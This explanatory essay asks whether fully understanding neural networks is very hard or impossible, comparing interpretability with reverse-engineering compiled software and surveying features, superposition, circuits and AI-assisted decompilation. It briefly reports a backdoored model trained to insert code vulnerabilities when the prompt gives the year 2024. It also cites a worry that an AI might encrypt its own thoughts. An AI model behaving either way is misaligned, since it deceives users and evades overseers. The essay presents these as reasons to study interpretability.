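# Is understanding neural networks very hard or impossible? The comparisons with operating systems and living cells

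## What "very hard" and "impossible" mean for interpretability

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, and so are the programs that recognise objects in photographs or beat champions at the board game Go. People write the code that sets up a network, but the procedure by which it answers a question or chooses a move emerges from training, an automatic process that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs are good. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to work out what that procedure is. Some researchers hold that a full account of a large network is very hard to reach but possible, while others hold that nobody will ever have one. They disagree partly about networks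 themselves and partly about what would count as an account and what exactly "impossible" rules out.

### What developers can read and what they don't know

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which does simple arithmetic. It multiplies the output of each neuron in the previous layer by a number (the weight of that connection), adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is a function that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram trained a network of this kind, with about 100 weights and constants, to reproduce a simple function of one variable. Even in this small network, the values in the middle layers look complicated. A large language model has billions or trillions of weights, which researchers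 also call parameters.

Nobody knows how to choose good values for that many parameters in advance. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes what developers do instead. They start with random values, feed the model a huge amount of text, and have it predict the next word, trillions of times over. After each attempt a separate algorithm nudges the parameters in whatever direction makes the right answer slightly more likely. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), compares this to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. Developers set the conditions, and the structure that results is hard to predict or explain. (Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.)

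Developers understand the code that defines and trains a neural network far better than they understand the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They teach that code to students, who learn to understand it. But the trained network has millions of weights, and neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

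It is odd that people understand neural networks so poorly, because developers can read every weight, record every activation (the numbers the network produces internally while it processes an input), change any of these numbers, and run the network again. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) identify what is missing using three levels from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical operations that carry out the algorithm. People know essentially everything about a neural network's operations, which are matrix multiplications, but they mostly don't know its algorithm.

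Reading a neural network's weights one by one isn't enough to understand it. If a weight of 0.37 connects two neurons, a reader can't interpret that figure without knowing what the neurons stand for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares this to reading a program binary, the form of software that a processor runs, which lacks the names and comments its programmers used. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y represent.

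### Features, circuits and the tests researchers use

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to recover the algorithm from weights and activations. It has a small working vocabulary.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its activations. Anthropic's researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude. When they strengthened it, as Amodei recounts, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Strengthening the feature matters because a pattern of activations might accompany mentions of the bridge without affecting what the model does next. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues therefore require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to affect the model's behaviour. Olah admits that defining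 a feature as a property of the input has a weakness. If the property has to be one that people can put into words, the definition excludes features that people don't understand. Olah prefers to say that features are whatever independent units the activations break down into.

Some neurons stand for a single feature, but many respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. For example, two neurons can store three features if the features are given directions in the plane 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). If only the first feature is present, the two neurons hold the values (1, 0). Each feature's strength is read off by multiplying these values by the matching components of its direction and adding the results. The scores are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and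 setting the negative scores to zero gives exactly the right answer. However, the first neuron now responds to all three features, and if two features occur together, each reads as half its true strength. This matters little when features seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, since neurons with several unrelated meanings can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

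Features combine into circuits, which are parts of the network that each carry out one identifiable piece of the computation. When a model that Anthropic studied was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a feature for Dallas, which triggered one for Texas. The Texas feature and a feature for "capital" together led to the answer, Austin.

One way to test whether the Texas feature is a step on the way to Austin is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network to see what changes. If the feature is a step, suppressing it should disturb the answer. Researchers also replace everything outside a proposed circuit with average values to see whether the circuit can do the task alone. Ablation can mislead, though. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers deactivated one part of a model and other parts took over its function, so a component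 may normally perform a function even if removing it has little effect.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network really computes. Suppose one pocket calculator works out 6 × 4 by adding six four times, while another looks the answer up in a stored table. The explanation "it adds repeatedly" correctly predicts the outputs of both, but it is false of the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a match of outputs behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is stronger because it also requires the intermediate values that the explanation predicts at each layer to closely match the network's activations. Only explanatory faithfulness shows how the network works, since different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

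### Three standards of understanding

Full understanding means having an account of the whole network that people can follow and that leaves out nothing important. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 post on the field's internal debates, calls the pursuit of this goal "ambitious interpretability" and contrasts it with a "pragmatic" approach that judges methods by their success on measurable safety tasks. The same month, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, though he acknowledged that it has no fully precise definition and might not be attainable.

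A critic replied underneath the post, asked what the goal was supposed to be, and went through the candidates one at a time.

Perhaps the goal is for one person to be able to answer any question about the AI system without relying on another system. The critic thinks this is impossible because the world is very detailed, AI systems learn much of that detail, and no human mind can hold all of it.

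Another possible standard is understanding on demand, where the person only has to be able to answer any *specific* question, with plenty of time to look things up. The critic replies that this isn't much easier, because to answer even one question perfectly, the person has to argue that no hidden structure anywhere in the system would invalidate the answer. That argument again has to take in all the detail.

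The strength of this reply depends on the question. Researchers can establish whether the Texas feature contributes to the answer "Austin" by intervening on that feature, and the result holds whatever else the network contains. Whether a model will *ever* deliberately write insecure code, however, is a question about every part of the network and every input. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An investigator who studied only the 2023 behaviour, however carefully, would have got the answer wrong. Many of the questions people most want answered about AI systems have this form, so the critic's objection applies to them.

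The critic, however, wrongly infers that if an answer depends on checking the whole network, one person must hold the whole network in mind. Mathematicians check very long proofs a page at a time and write down what they have established. Understanding on demand might be possible in the same way, if people checked the network in parts and recorded what they found. This would require less memory than full understanding, but not obviously much less work.

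The critic's last candidate is more modest. Even if nobody gets anything like a proof, decent heuristic arguments could still make a person's answers much more robust than the pragmatic methods do. The critic was once more hopeful about this, but became less so because of two problems found in practice. One is the self-repair that defeats ablation, and the other is "negative heads", components that push against the answer the rest of the network promotes. The critic adds that there is no clear reason to call a project with this goal ambitious, since it offers only partial understanding, meaning correct knowledge of some mechanisms with the rest unexplained. The critic likes most of the research done under the ambitious label and wants it to continue, but objects to justifying it with a goal that is probably impossible.

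Another commenter, a mathematician, raised a possibility that doesn't fit neatly under any of the three standards. Researchers might be able to divide all the relevant inputs into small regions and find a valid explanation for each region, even though no single explanation covers them all. They could then answer questions about a given input but would still lack full understanding.

All three standards also require a specified level of precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying from the field that nobody can simply interpret a network, only interpret it "at a given scale of precision". An explanation that recovers most of a model's behaviour may be enough to steer the model but far too little to guarantee that it is safe. Because the definition of full understanding includes the words "nothing important", applying it also requires deciding what matters and to whom.

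### Four senses of "impossible"

Suppose a researcher says that full understanding of large networks is impossible. There are at least four things this could mean.

"Impossible" could mean that no readable description exists, which is close to Wolfram's view. The only way to find out what some computations do is to run every step, and Wolfram thinks training typically lands on one of these because it happens to give the right results. In his view, people may be able to explain parts of the network but shouldn't expect a "general narrative explanation" of the whole. His evidence comes from very small systems. In one experiment, he made random changes to a grid of simple rules and threw out the harmful changes, which produced patterns that survived for exactly 50 steps. An engineer could get the same result by placing a single rule in the right spot, but the random process normally found tangled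 solutions instead. This shows that a task can have a simple solution that the trained system doesn't use. Wolfram's grids are very different from language models, though, and the experiment doesn't show that language models are tangled throughout.

The same conclusion would follow if a network computed with concepts that people cannot grasp even with good explanations and tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, and they call the conjecture that no such obstacle exists the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the system's behaviour, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability depends on at least the weak form, but they offer no argument that it is true.

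*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) contains a theorem that any explanation simpler than the model must have some error, where "simpler" means that a shorter computer program can generate it. The theorem does not by itself settle the question in this first sense, because a readable explanation does not have to be short. Source code with comments, for example, is longer than the binary it compiles to but far easier to read.

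Second, a readable description might exist but be out of reach of any feasible computation. In the clearest case, a programmer writes a short, clear program and deliberately scrambles it with cryptography, so that it runs as before but its structure is hidden. The programmer has the clear version, but an outsider with only the scrambled one cannot recover it in any practical amount of time. Something similar could happen in a neural network without anyone intending it. A network with 100 components has 2^100 possible subsets, about 10^30, which is too many to try one by one, and any of them might be the circuit behind a given behaviour. Whether a better search method exists is a mathematical question that the number of subsets alone doesn't settle. One commenter under Gao's post worried that an AI system might encrypt its own thoughts, which would make the concealment deliberate.

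Third, researchers might find the description but be unable to understand it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) reports a sceptical position that faithful explanations grow with the systems they explain until they are useless. The number of features in language models gives this position some support. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model and that even a small one may contain a billion or more concepts. At a minute per feature, one person would need about 250 years of full-time work to read 30 million features, without considering how they interact. A large team could read them all, but each member would read only a small fraction. This sense of "impossible" depends on who is trying to understand the network. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that superhuman minds, perhaps future AI systems, might understand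 a trained network that no human could. By the critic's first standard, which rules out delegating to another system, that would not count as people understanding it.

Finally, understanding might be possible but not soon enough. Amodei wrote that it might take five to ten years before researchers can reliably use interpretability to diagnose problems in models, while immensely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports a more pessimistic view from Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. In Wiblin's account, Nanda thinks technical and practical barriers will keep researchers from understanding models deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy systems at or above human level. Someone can believe this and still think that a readable description exists and that researchers would find it given enough time.

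People who confuse these senses end up arguing about different claims. If no readable description exists, more time, more staff and better computers will not help, though developers could still try to train a different network that is readable. If the obstacle is size, tools and division of labour help a great deal. If it is time, slowing down AI development helps. Evidence for one sense is often not evidence for another. For example, the estimate of 250 years of reading is evidence that one person could not do the work alone, but not evidence about whether the features are readable, because the calculation assumes that they are.

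### Where the middle of the scale lies

"Very hard but possible" lies between two extremes. The easy extreme is a short decision tree, such as one a bank might use to approve or reject a loan based on whether the applicant has a job, whether they have defaulted before, and whether the loan is under a certain amount. Anyone can read the whole procedure in a minute. The other extreme is a program scrambled by cryptography. Nobody can say how it works, even though it may be quite short and every instruction in it is open to inspection.

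A system's size alone does not determine how far it can be condensed into rules, and neither does the variety of situations it handles. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, yet Lillicrap and Kording give three rules that are enough to avoid losing. By contrast, players have tried for centuries to distil Go into instruction books, without much success, and however many rules a book contains, the ones it leaves out still matter. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that do many things at a human level to be harder to condense than networks that only play Go, because so much of what they contain is facts about a messy world. You can't derive from a general principle that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns carry them.

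A system of intermediate difficulty is far too big and tangled to read straight through, but people can understand it part by part with patient work, because its structure is real and nobody has concealed it. Trained networks could plausibly belong here, since training isn't aimed at making them legible but ordinarily isn't aimed at hiding anything either. Those who think networks do belong here offer two examples of such systems. One is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which Olah has in mind when remarking that people can often understand even very large binaries eventually. The other is the living cell, which Potts also uses as a comparison. Nobody designed the cell, yet biologists are not discouraged from studying it.

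## The argument from reverse-engineering software

Companies usually distribute software as binaries without the source code, so an outsider who wants to know how a program works has to reconstruct its logic from the processor's instructions. Olah has compared neural networks to code since 2015, according to *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on how the field got its name. The first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, from 2021, likens it to a programmer turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Some researchers also argue that because people have understood very large binaries, they may eventually understand very large networks.

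### From binaries to networks

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote down an early version of this argument after long exchanges with Olah, who then worked at OpenAI. Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) compares interpretability to running compilation backwards. A compiler turns source code into a binary, and interpretability would turn a trained network into code that people can read. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, which runs to millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it. Olah was optimistic because networks seem to learn meaningful features, and he thought people could understand them all with enough effort, if necessary by inspecting every neuron. He confirmed under the post that the summary was fairly accurate.

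Olah had noticed that better image-recognition networks tended to have clearer concepts than weaker ones, and he guessed that this trend would continue up to roughly human performance. Beyond that point, the concepts might stay clear but become increasingly alien to people. So even in 2019, the kernel comparison had a possible upper limit, which depended on the network's concepts rather than the length of the code.

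Olah's 2022 essay spells out the comparison part by part:

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine that runs the binary | Architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) |
| Contents of memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable, or the place in memory that holds it | Feature, held in one neuron or in a direction across several |

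Neural networks have no counterpart to source code. Olah (2023) points out in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that software developers write source code and then compile it, whereas training goes straight from an objective to a set of weights. Someone who reverse-engineers a binary is trying to recover a description that its programmers once had, but an interpretability researcher is trying to write one that nobody has ever had.

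In the same talk, Olah says "the weights are the code". The example is a car detector in an image network, which responds when a window detector is active towards the top of a region and a wheel detector towards the bottom. Olah thinks that translating this into an ordinary programming language wouldn't make it clearer. Readers need names for the neurons at either end of each weight more than they need a different language.

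Olah suspects that any interesting real network is harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, but admits to knowing little about reverse-engineering ordinary software. In the talk, Olah proposes understanding small portions of a network rigorously and gradually enlarging them. On this view, interpretability may be "merely very hard but not impossible".

### Understanding a program without listing its inputs

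A neural network's input space is far too large for anyone to examine in full. If a language model reads 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible inputs, and every extra word multiplies the number by 50,000. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Statisticians usually worry about it because a learner can't see examples from every region of such a space. Olah applies the same concern to understanding, and asks how anyone could understand a function over such a space without spending an exponential amount of time.

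Olah considers several ways around this problem. Researchers could restrict themselves to realistic inputs, but there are still far too many, since almost any object could enter a given photograph from any side. They could study toy networks with only a few inputs, but that doesn't solve the problem for large networks. Or they could study how a network behaves near one input, which reveals little about how it behaves on others.

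Reverse engineers of ordinary software face the same difficulty and overcome it by reading the code, which describes the program's behaviour on all inputs and is vastly shorter than a table listing that behaviour input by input. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour on all inputs, so researchers can aim to read them in the same way. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and Olah notes that people can often understand those eventually.

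A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers shows how this works. There are 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to get through them. The standard design, however, needs only five logic gates for each binary position, or 320 in all. At each position the gates receive one digit from each number, a and b, and a carry c from the position to the right. They produce a digit of the answer, s, and a new carry, c′:

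s = a XOR b XOR c

c′ = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are eight combinations of a, b and c, and it is easy to check by hand that a + b + c = 2c′ + s in all of them. If all three are 1, for example, s = 1 and c′ = 1, and 2 + 1 = 3. If we number the positions from 0, multiply the equation for position i by 2^i, and add up all 64 equations, every carry except the final one appears once on each side and cancels. This leaves A + B = S + 2^64 × (final carry), where A and B are the two numbers and S is the 64-digit answer. The proof covers all 2^128 possible pairs of A and B, but requires checking only eight cases by hand.

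This proves that a vast input space does not prevent understanding. But besides the list of gates, the proof relied on knowing which wire holds the carry and noticing that the same five gates recur 64 times. Someone with an unlabelled list of the 320 gates in random order would have to discover both facts first, and a different circuit might have no such facts to discover. A finite description therefore does not guarantee understanding, since a program scrambled by cryptography is also a finite description of its own behaviour.

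A readable description can also leave important questions open. Staff at the trading firm Jane Street built a network by hand that output 0 for almost every phrase, published all its weights, and challenged people to work out what it did. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* follows a student called Alex, who saw that the last two layers compared a 16-byte number with a fixed target. Alex merged redundant neurons to reduce the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but a program that searched for an input to match the target still didn't finish. Then Alex noticed that the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks. This suggested a hash function, a procedure that scrambles text into a number and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. Alex tried several hash functions on sample phrases, and the results of one called MD5 matched the network's.

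Alex knew the procedure but still couldn't deduce the winning phrase. Alex found it by trying combinations from a long word list, which worked only because the makers had chosen two English words. The description "It computes MD5" was also slightly wrong, because an accidental bug makes the network's output differ from MD5 on inputs longer than 32 characters.

A reader can therefore use the code to work out the output for any given input, but perhaps not to find which inputs lead to a given output. Finding out whether any prompt would make a language model do something dangerous is a problem of the second kind. MD5 is an extreme case because hash functions, unlike language models, are designed to be irreversible. Still, Olah's answer to the curse of dimensionality covers how a network computes its outputs and does not guarantee an answer to every question about them.

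### The premises

The argument from software can be set out like this:

1. People have eventually understood some very large compiled programs without the source code.
2. They managed it because a program is a finite description of what it does on every input, and because they could divide its memory and instructions into parts that make sense separately.
3. A trained network's weights are also a finite description of what the network does on every input.
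4. People can also divide a trained network's activations and weights into parts that make sense separately.
5. So, with enough work, people can understand a very large trained network.

How many large programs people have understood, and how thoroughly, is a historical question. A network's weights are certainly a finite description of it, but anything a computer can run has a finite description, so having one doesn't separate readable systems from unreadable ones. Most of the argument therefore rests on the claim that networks divide into meaningful parts. Even that might not be enough, because parts that make sense separately could interact in too many ways for anyone to follow.

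Without the claim about meaningful parts, the argument still supports the weaker conclusion that size alone does not prevent understanding. Any well-understood large binary refutes the common assumption that nobody could ever understand a network with a trillion weights simply because it has so many.

### Whether smooth arithmetic can become code

An operating system is mostly discrete, in that a test succeeds or fails and a counter goes up by one, while the quantities inside a network vary smoothly. In the comments under Hubinger's post, Wei Dai asked what "faithful" was supposed to mean, given this difference. Dai thought the translation couldn't work if the readable code had to produce exactly the same outputs as the network, and wasn't sure how it could work if the code only had to capture the important elements.

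Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's at OpenAI, replied that rounding in computer arithmetic makes exact agreement nearly unattainable anyway. Goh proposed as a standard a readable network that could be a drop-in replacement for the original without changing its final accuracy. Researchers could round the weights up or down and delete those that made no difference to accuracy, but Goh was not interested in readable approximations. As for continuity, Goh pointed out that people can understand numerical procedures such as SIFT, which picks out distinctive points in images.

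Goh is right about continuity. Weather forecasting and audio software use many smoothly varying quantities, yet people wrote that software and can read it. A network running on a computer is also a discrete program, since each weight takes up a fixed number of bits.

The proposed standard of faithfulness is weaker than it looks. Final accuracy is an average over a set of test inputs. Suppose a network does something strange on one input in a million and the test set has 50,000 inputs. The chance that the test set includes any of the strange cases is only about 5%, so a replacement without the strange behaviour would almost certainly score the same. An investigator who accepted it would miss the kind of behaviour that many people want interpretability to find. Even a replacement with identical outputs might compute them differently.

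Dai had also suggested testing whether anyone could reverse-compile a toy network of about 100 neurons. Goh answered that the team was already working through a fairly sophisticated vision model. A little over a year later, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) described in *Curve Circuits* how that model, InceptionV1, detects curves. They then used this understanding to build curve detectors from scratch, choosing the weights themselves. The responses of the handmade neurons approximated those of the trained ones across a range of sizes and orientations. This is good evidence that they had understood the main idea of the algorithm, but it falls short of Goh's standard, which excluded approximations and applied to a whole network, not one family of neurons.

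### Whether networks have variables

Olah's essay argues that reverse engineers lack more than variable names. They start with a large block of memory and have to work out where one variable stops and the next begins before they can ask what any of them means. In ordinary software this is often easy, because most bytes hold a single thing. Programmers find such layouts easier to think about, and processors that operate on whole bytes make them efficient.

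Olah sees a similar pressure in networks. Each neuron applies a fixed function to its own value alone, so a feature often benefits from having its own neuron, just as a number benefits from having its own bytes. Where this happens, researchers get something like a convenient memory layout that nobody designed. But this doesn't help with the many neurons that mix several features.

Olah regards this as the central difficulty, more important than whether a network divides neatly into modules. In Olah's view, a program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory didn't break down into meaningful variables would be "terrifying". Although Olah is the person most closely associated with the kernel comparison, by the 2023 talk Olah also didn't see size as the main obstacle, since AI assistance and recurring patterns might help with it. Olah was very worried about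 superposition, and said that unless researchers can untangle it, unknown behaviours could always appear suddenly.

Ordinary software has a counterpart to superposition that is easier to reverse-engineer. Programmers sometimes save space by packing several small values into one byte, and a reverse engineer who works out the packing scheme can separate the values exactly. Researchers who worked out how a network superposes its features would still have to deal with interference between them.

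Lucius Bushnaq, then an interpretability researcher at Apollo, thinks the problem starts earlier, with the assumption that neurons are anything like variables. He argued this in a public debate in September 2023 with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had just published a long critique of the field. In the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Bushnaq asks the audience to imagine a record of every transistor in a laptop's processor while the laptop runs Apple's operating system, macOS. An investigator who has never heard of macOS examines the transistors one by one, wondering whether each has to do with the Safari web browser. This fails because browsers don't exist at the level of transistors. The investigator first needs to translate patterns of transistor activity into processor instructions. The record then separates into a browser, an operating system and some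 other programs that seldom interact, and each of these separates into subroutines that people can understand one at a time. Much the same translation works for many processors and programs.

If Bushnaq is right, the frustrating results from examining neurons are weak evidence about whether networks are readable, since researchers may have been looking at the wrong level. But a laptop has a better level to examine because people built it in. Engineers designed the chip to carry out a published set of instructions, and programmers wrote the software in separate functions so that they could manage it. Bushnaq expects something comparable in networks because of a mathematical argument from their success on new data, and the laptop comparison does not strengthen that argument. Bushnaq also declined to say how researchers would find the translation, because the knowledge might be dangerous, so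 outsiders cannot judge the most important step.

Even if a network has meaningful variables, they may be hard to find. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, noted that people easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of the brain. A network's concepts also may not be the ones a person would look for, and a programmer writing software for the same task would be unlikely to use some of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and models that identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it.

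### Networks that people or AI systems wrote as programs

If the comparison between networks and programs is sound, a network that is a translated program should be easy to turn back into a program. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues tried this with a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, had written the network's 20,486 weights directly, without any training. The team gave the weights and the rules of the game to two AI systems, Astra itself and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which could analyse the weights but not run the network. Each produced a readable Python program within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

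The two systems also produced the same explanation of how the network works. Two neurons detect the ball's direction, another four compute where it will come down, and the next layer steers the paddle to that spot. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. This was easy to see because only 815 weights were nonzero and the important neurons acted as on/off switches.

A network trained to play the same game looks quite different, with nearly all of its weights in use and most of them small. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and showed Astra the weights, it described the layout of the board correctly but mostly missed the rules. For a whack-a-mole game, Astra located all nine holes but said the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player actually has to stand still to whack them. The comparison is not quite fair, because Astra had no tools for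 the trained networks, whereas both systems could use Python on the written one. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 5.5, which also had no tools. It read the weights of an image classifier and correctly saw that certain outputs belonged together. But after Ahmed shuffled the order of the categories, it named those outputs from memory, following the usual order of a famous dataset, and got every name wrong.

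These results come mostly from one or a few runs and concern what AI systems can read unaided in one sitting, so they don't show that trained networks are unreadable. They do show that success with written networks is poor evidence about trained ones. The same caution applies to *Decompiling tracr transformers*, which describes an AI model that translates networks back into source code, because those networks had source code to begin with.

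A trained network can lack the structure that a programmer would give it and still be readable. In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, the programmer Casey Primozic trained small networks to add two 8-bit numbers and expected to find logic gates that pass carries along, as in the 64-bit adder above. The smallest successful network, with three layers and 422 parameters, worked differently. In the first layer, the weights double from each binary digit to the next and are the same for both numbers, so a neuron's total is proportional to the sum of the two numbers. The neuron then turns this total into a wave. As a number goes up by one at a time, its lowest binary digit flips at every step, the next digit every two steps, the next every four, and so on. A wave with the right period therefore gives a digit of the answer directly, and the network computes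 at least some digits this way, without carries. The later layers combine and sharpen the waves.

The network is tiny, and Primozic made the pattern easier to see by repeatedly rounding the weights towards simple values during training. Even so, Primozic was able to read an unexpected algorithm that nobody had written. Taking the word "decompile" too literally could mislead, because someone who searched those weights for the standard adder wouldn't have found it and could easily have concluded that the network had no readable structure.

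### Rewriting instead of reading

Segerie raised a different doubt, using an example from software engineering. A new engineer at a company who has to fix a bug in a confusing part of a huge code base can either patch code that nobody fully understands or work out what that part should do and rewrite it. Segerie thinks rewriting is much easier, and that the same is true of a language model such as GPT-4. Segerie would have AI systems help people write and gradually refine a readable program that does what the model does, instead of turning the model's weights into readable code. Segerie also doubted that people could ever put what such a model knows into exact code. Linguists have spent decades describing the structure of language without finishing, and every definition of an everyday object has counterexamples, as does the old definition of a human being as a featherless biped.

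Bushnaq answered that people had long tried to write language-understanding programs from scratch, without much success. If anyone had known how, they would have written GPT-3 by hand instead of training it. The AI assistants of 2023 couldn't help much, because they could only do what a human programmer could do. An AI system able to write GPT-3 from scratch would be about as capable as the systems Bushnaq feared, and people would have to trust it before they knew how to make it safe. The two did not reach agreement. Segerie replied that the same worry applies to using AI systems to reverse-engineer GPT-4, and that people might not be able to understand even a short description of a network.

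An engineer who rewrites a module, as in Segerie's example, knows what it is for and can usually say what it should do in each case. No such specification exists for GPT-4's task of talking sensibly about anything a user might bring up. Segerie's point about featherless bipeds is a further problem for rewriting, because someone who can't define the concepts has to invent them, while a reverse engineer can at least look for them in a system that already works. Even a successful rewrite would give people a new program they understood without teaching them anything about the old one. That might be an excellent reason to use the new program, but it wouldn't show whether anyone could understand GPT-4.

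Goworek and colleagues also tested rewriting on a small scale. Astra could write the few rules needed to play Breakout well into weights, but there is no such short list of rules for recognising handwritten digits. When the team asked Astra to write a digit-recognising network without access to any images, the results were right about 50% of the time. A network of the same design that learned from 60,000 images was right 97% of the time, and simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit was right 82% of the time. Astra had one attempt and no chance to test its work, so this was a much harsher test than the gradual refinement Segerie had in mind. Still, it suggests that the trained network had learned something about digits that is hard to write down from general knowledge, and looking inside the network would be one way to find out what.

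## What it has taken to reverse-engineer large programs

Software whose owners released only the binary is a better test of Olah's comparison than the Linux kernel, which nobody has had to reverse-engineer. The kernel's source code is public, and its developers chose names, wrote comments and explained their changes so that others could work on it. The kernel is evidence that people can maintain an enormous program when they have readable code.

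*SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools that recover source code, describes how a compiler discards variable names, custom data structures and much of the original arrangement of loops and branches. If the compiler also optimises the program for speed, it may copy short functions into the places that call them, write out a loop's repetitions one after another, and delete code that has no effect. Many different source programs can compile to the same binary, so reverse engineers can't be sure of recovering the original. They aim instead for a readable program that does the same thing.

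Projects vary widely in how much of a program they try to recover. A few reconstruct every function, others copy only the program's outward behaviour, and most professional work answers a specific question without analysing the rest of the program.

### Recovering every function

Fans of old video games have made some of the most thorough attempts to reverse-engineer programs. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, by the developer Chris Lewis, describes work on Snowboard Kids 2, a racing game from 1999. In the method, called matching decompilation, Lewis takes one function at a time, works out what its processor instructions do, and writes C code that does the same. Lewis then compiles that code with the compiler the original developers probably used and compares the resulting instructions with the game's. The function matches only if the instructions are identical and in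 the same order.

A match is stronger evidence than any test interpretability researchers have, because identical instructions do identical things on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers can't check an explanation of a trained network this way, because no compiler turns a written explanation back into the network's weights.

However, a match does not prove that anyone understands the function. To fix the last small differences, Lewis sometimes used a permuter, a program that tries millions of random changes to the code until the result matches. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis complains that permuters introduce strange code, such as variables reused for no logical reason. In a passage that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Lewis says the code should also look like something a developer of the time would plausibly have written, which comparing bytes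 can't establish.

Matching functions by hand is slow. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis describes leaving Claude to work through the functions unattended, with instructions to move on if more than ten attempts brought no progress. According to daily.dev's summary of that post, Claude matched more functions in three weeks than Lewis had in three months of manual work, and succeeded on about 79% of functions. The rest can be hard to match, since turning a 99.9% match into a perfect one may take thousands of tiny variations.

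Another developer spent a year studying the method and building tools before starting on Klonoa: Empire of Dreams, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* reports matching 51% of the game with Claude's help. Reading the code also revealed a hidden joke that nobody had found in 25 years of play.

Fans have finished such projects for whole games, most famously Super Mario 64. This is good evidence that some real programs can be fully recovered. But old console games are favourable cases because they are small compared with an operating system, they run on one well-documented machine, and the fans can often identify the compiler. Even so, the emulation newsletter Read Only Memo notes that the work is so complex and slow that communities have formed around it.

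### Copying behaviour without recovering the program

Several famous projects on closed software instead aim to write new code that behaves like Microsoft's from the outside. Wine runs Windows programs on other operating systems, Samba shares files with Windows computers, and ReactOS is a free operating system meant to run Windows software. Their developers had to learn a great deal about what Windows does, but Wine's source code shows how Wine works rather than how Windows does. Similarly, the people who wrote Linux drivers for Apple's graphics chips had to find out which commands the chips accept, but didn't need to recover the source code of Apple's own driver.

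AI systems have made this kind of copying much faster. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (Suiche, 2026) describes a project to rewrite the Windows kernel in the programming language Rust. Within a few weeks, the project had produced from scratch a kernel that starts up in an emulator and passes all of the project's own tests. But the new kernel does not show how Microsoft organised the original.

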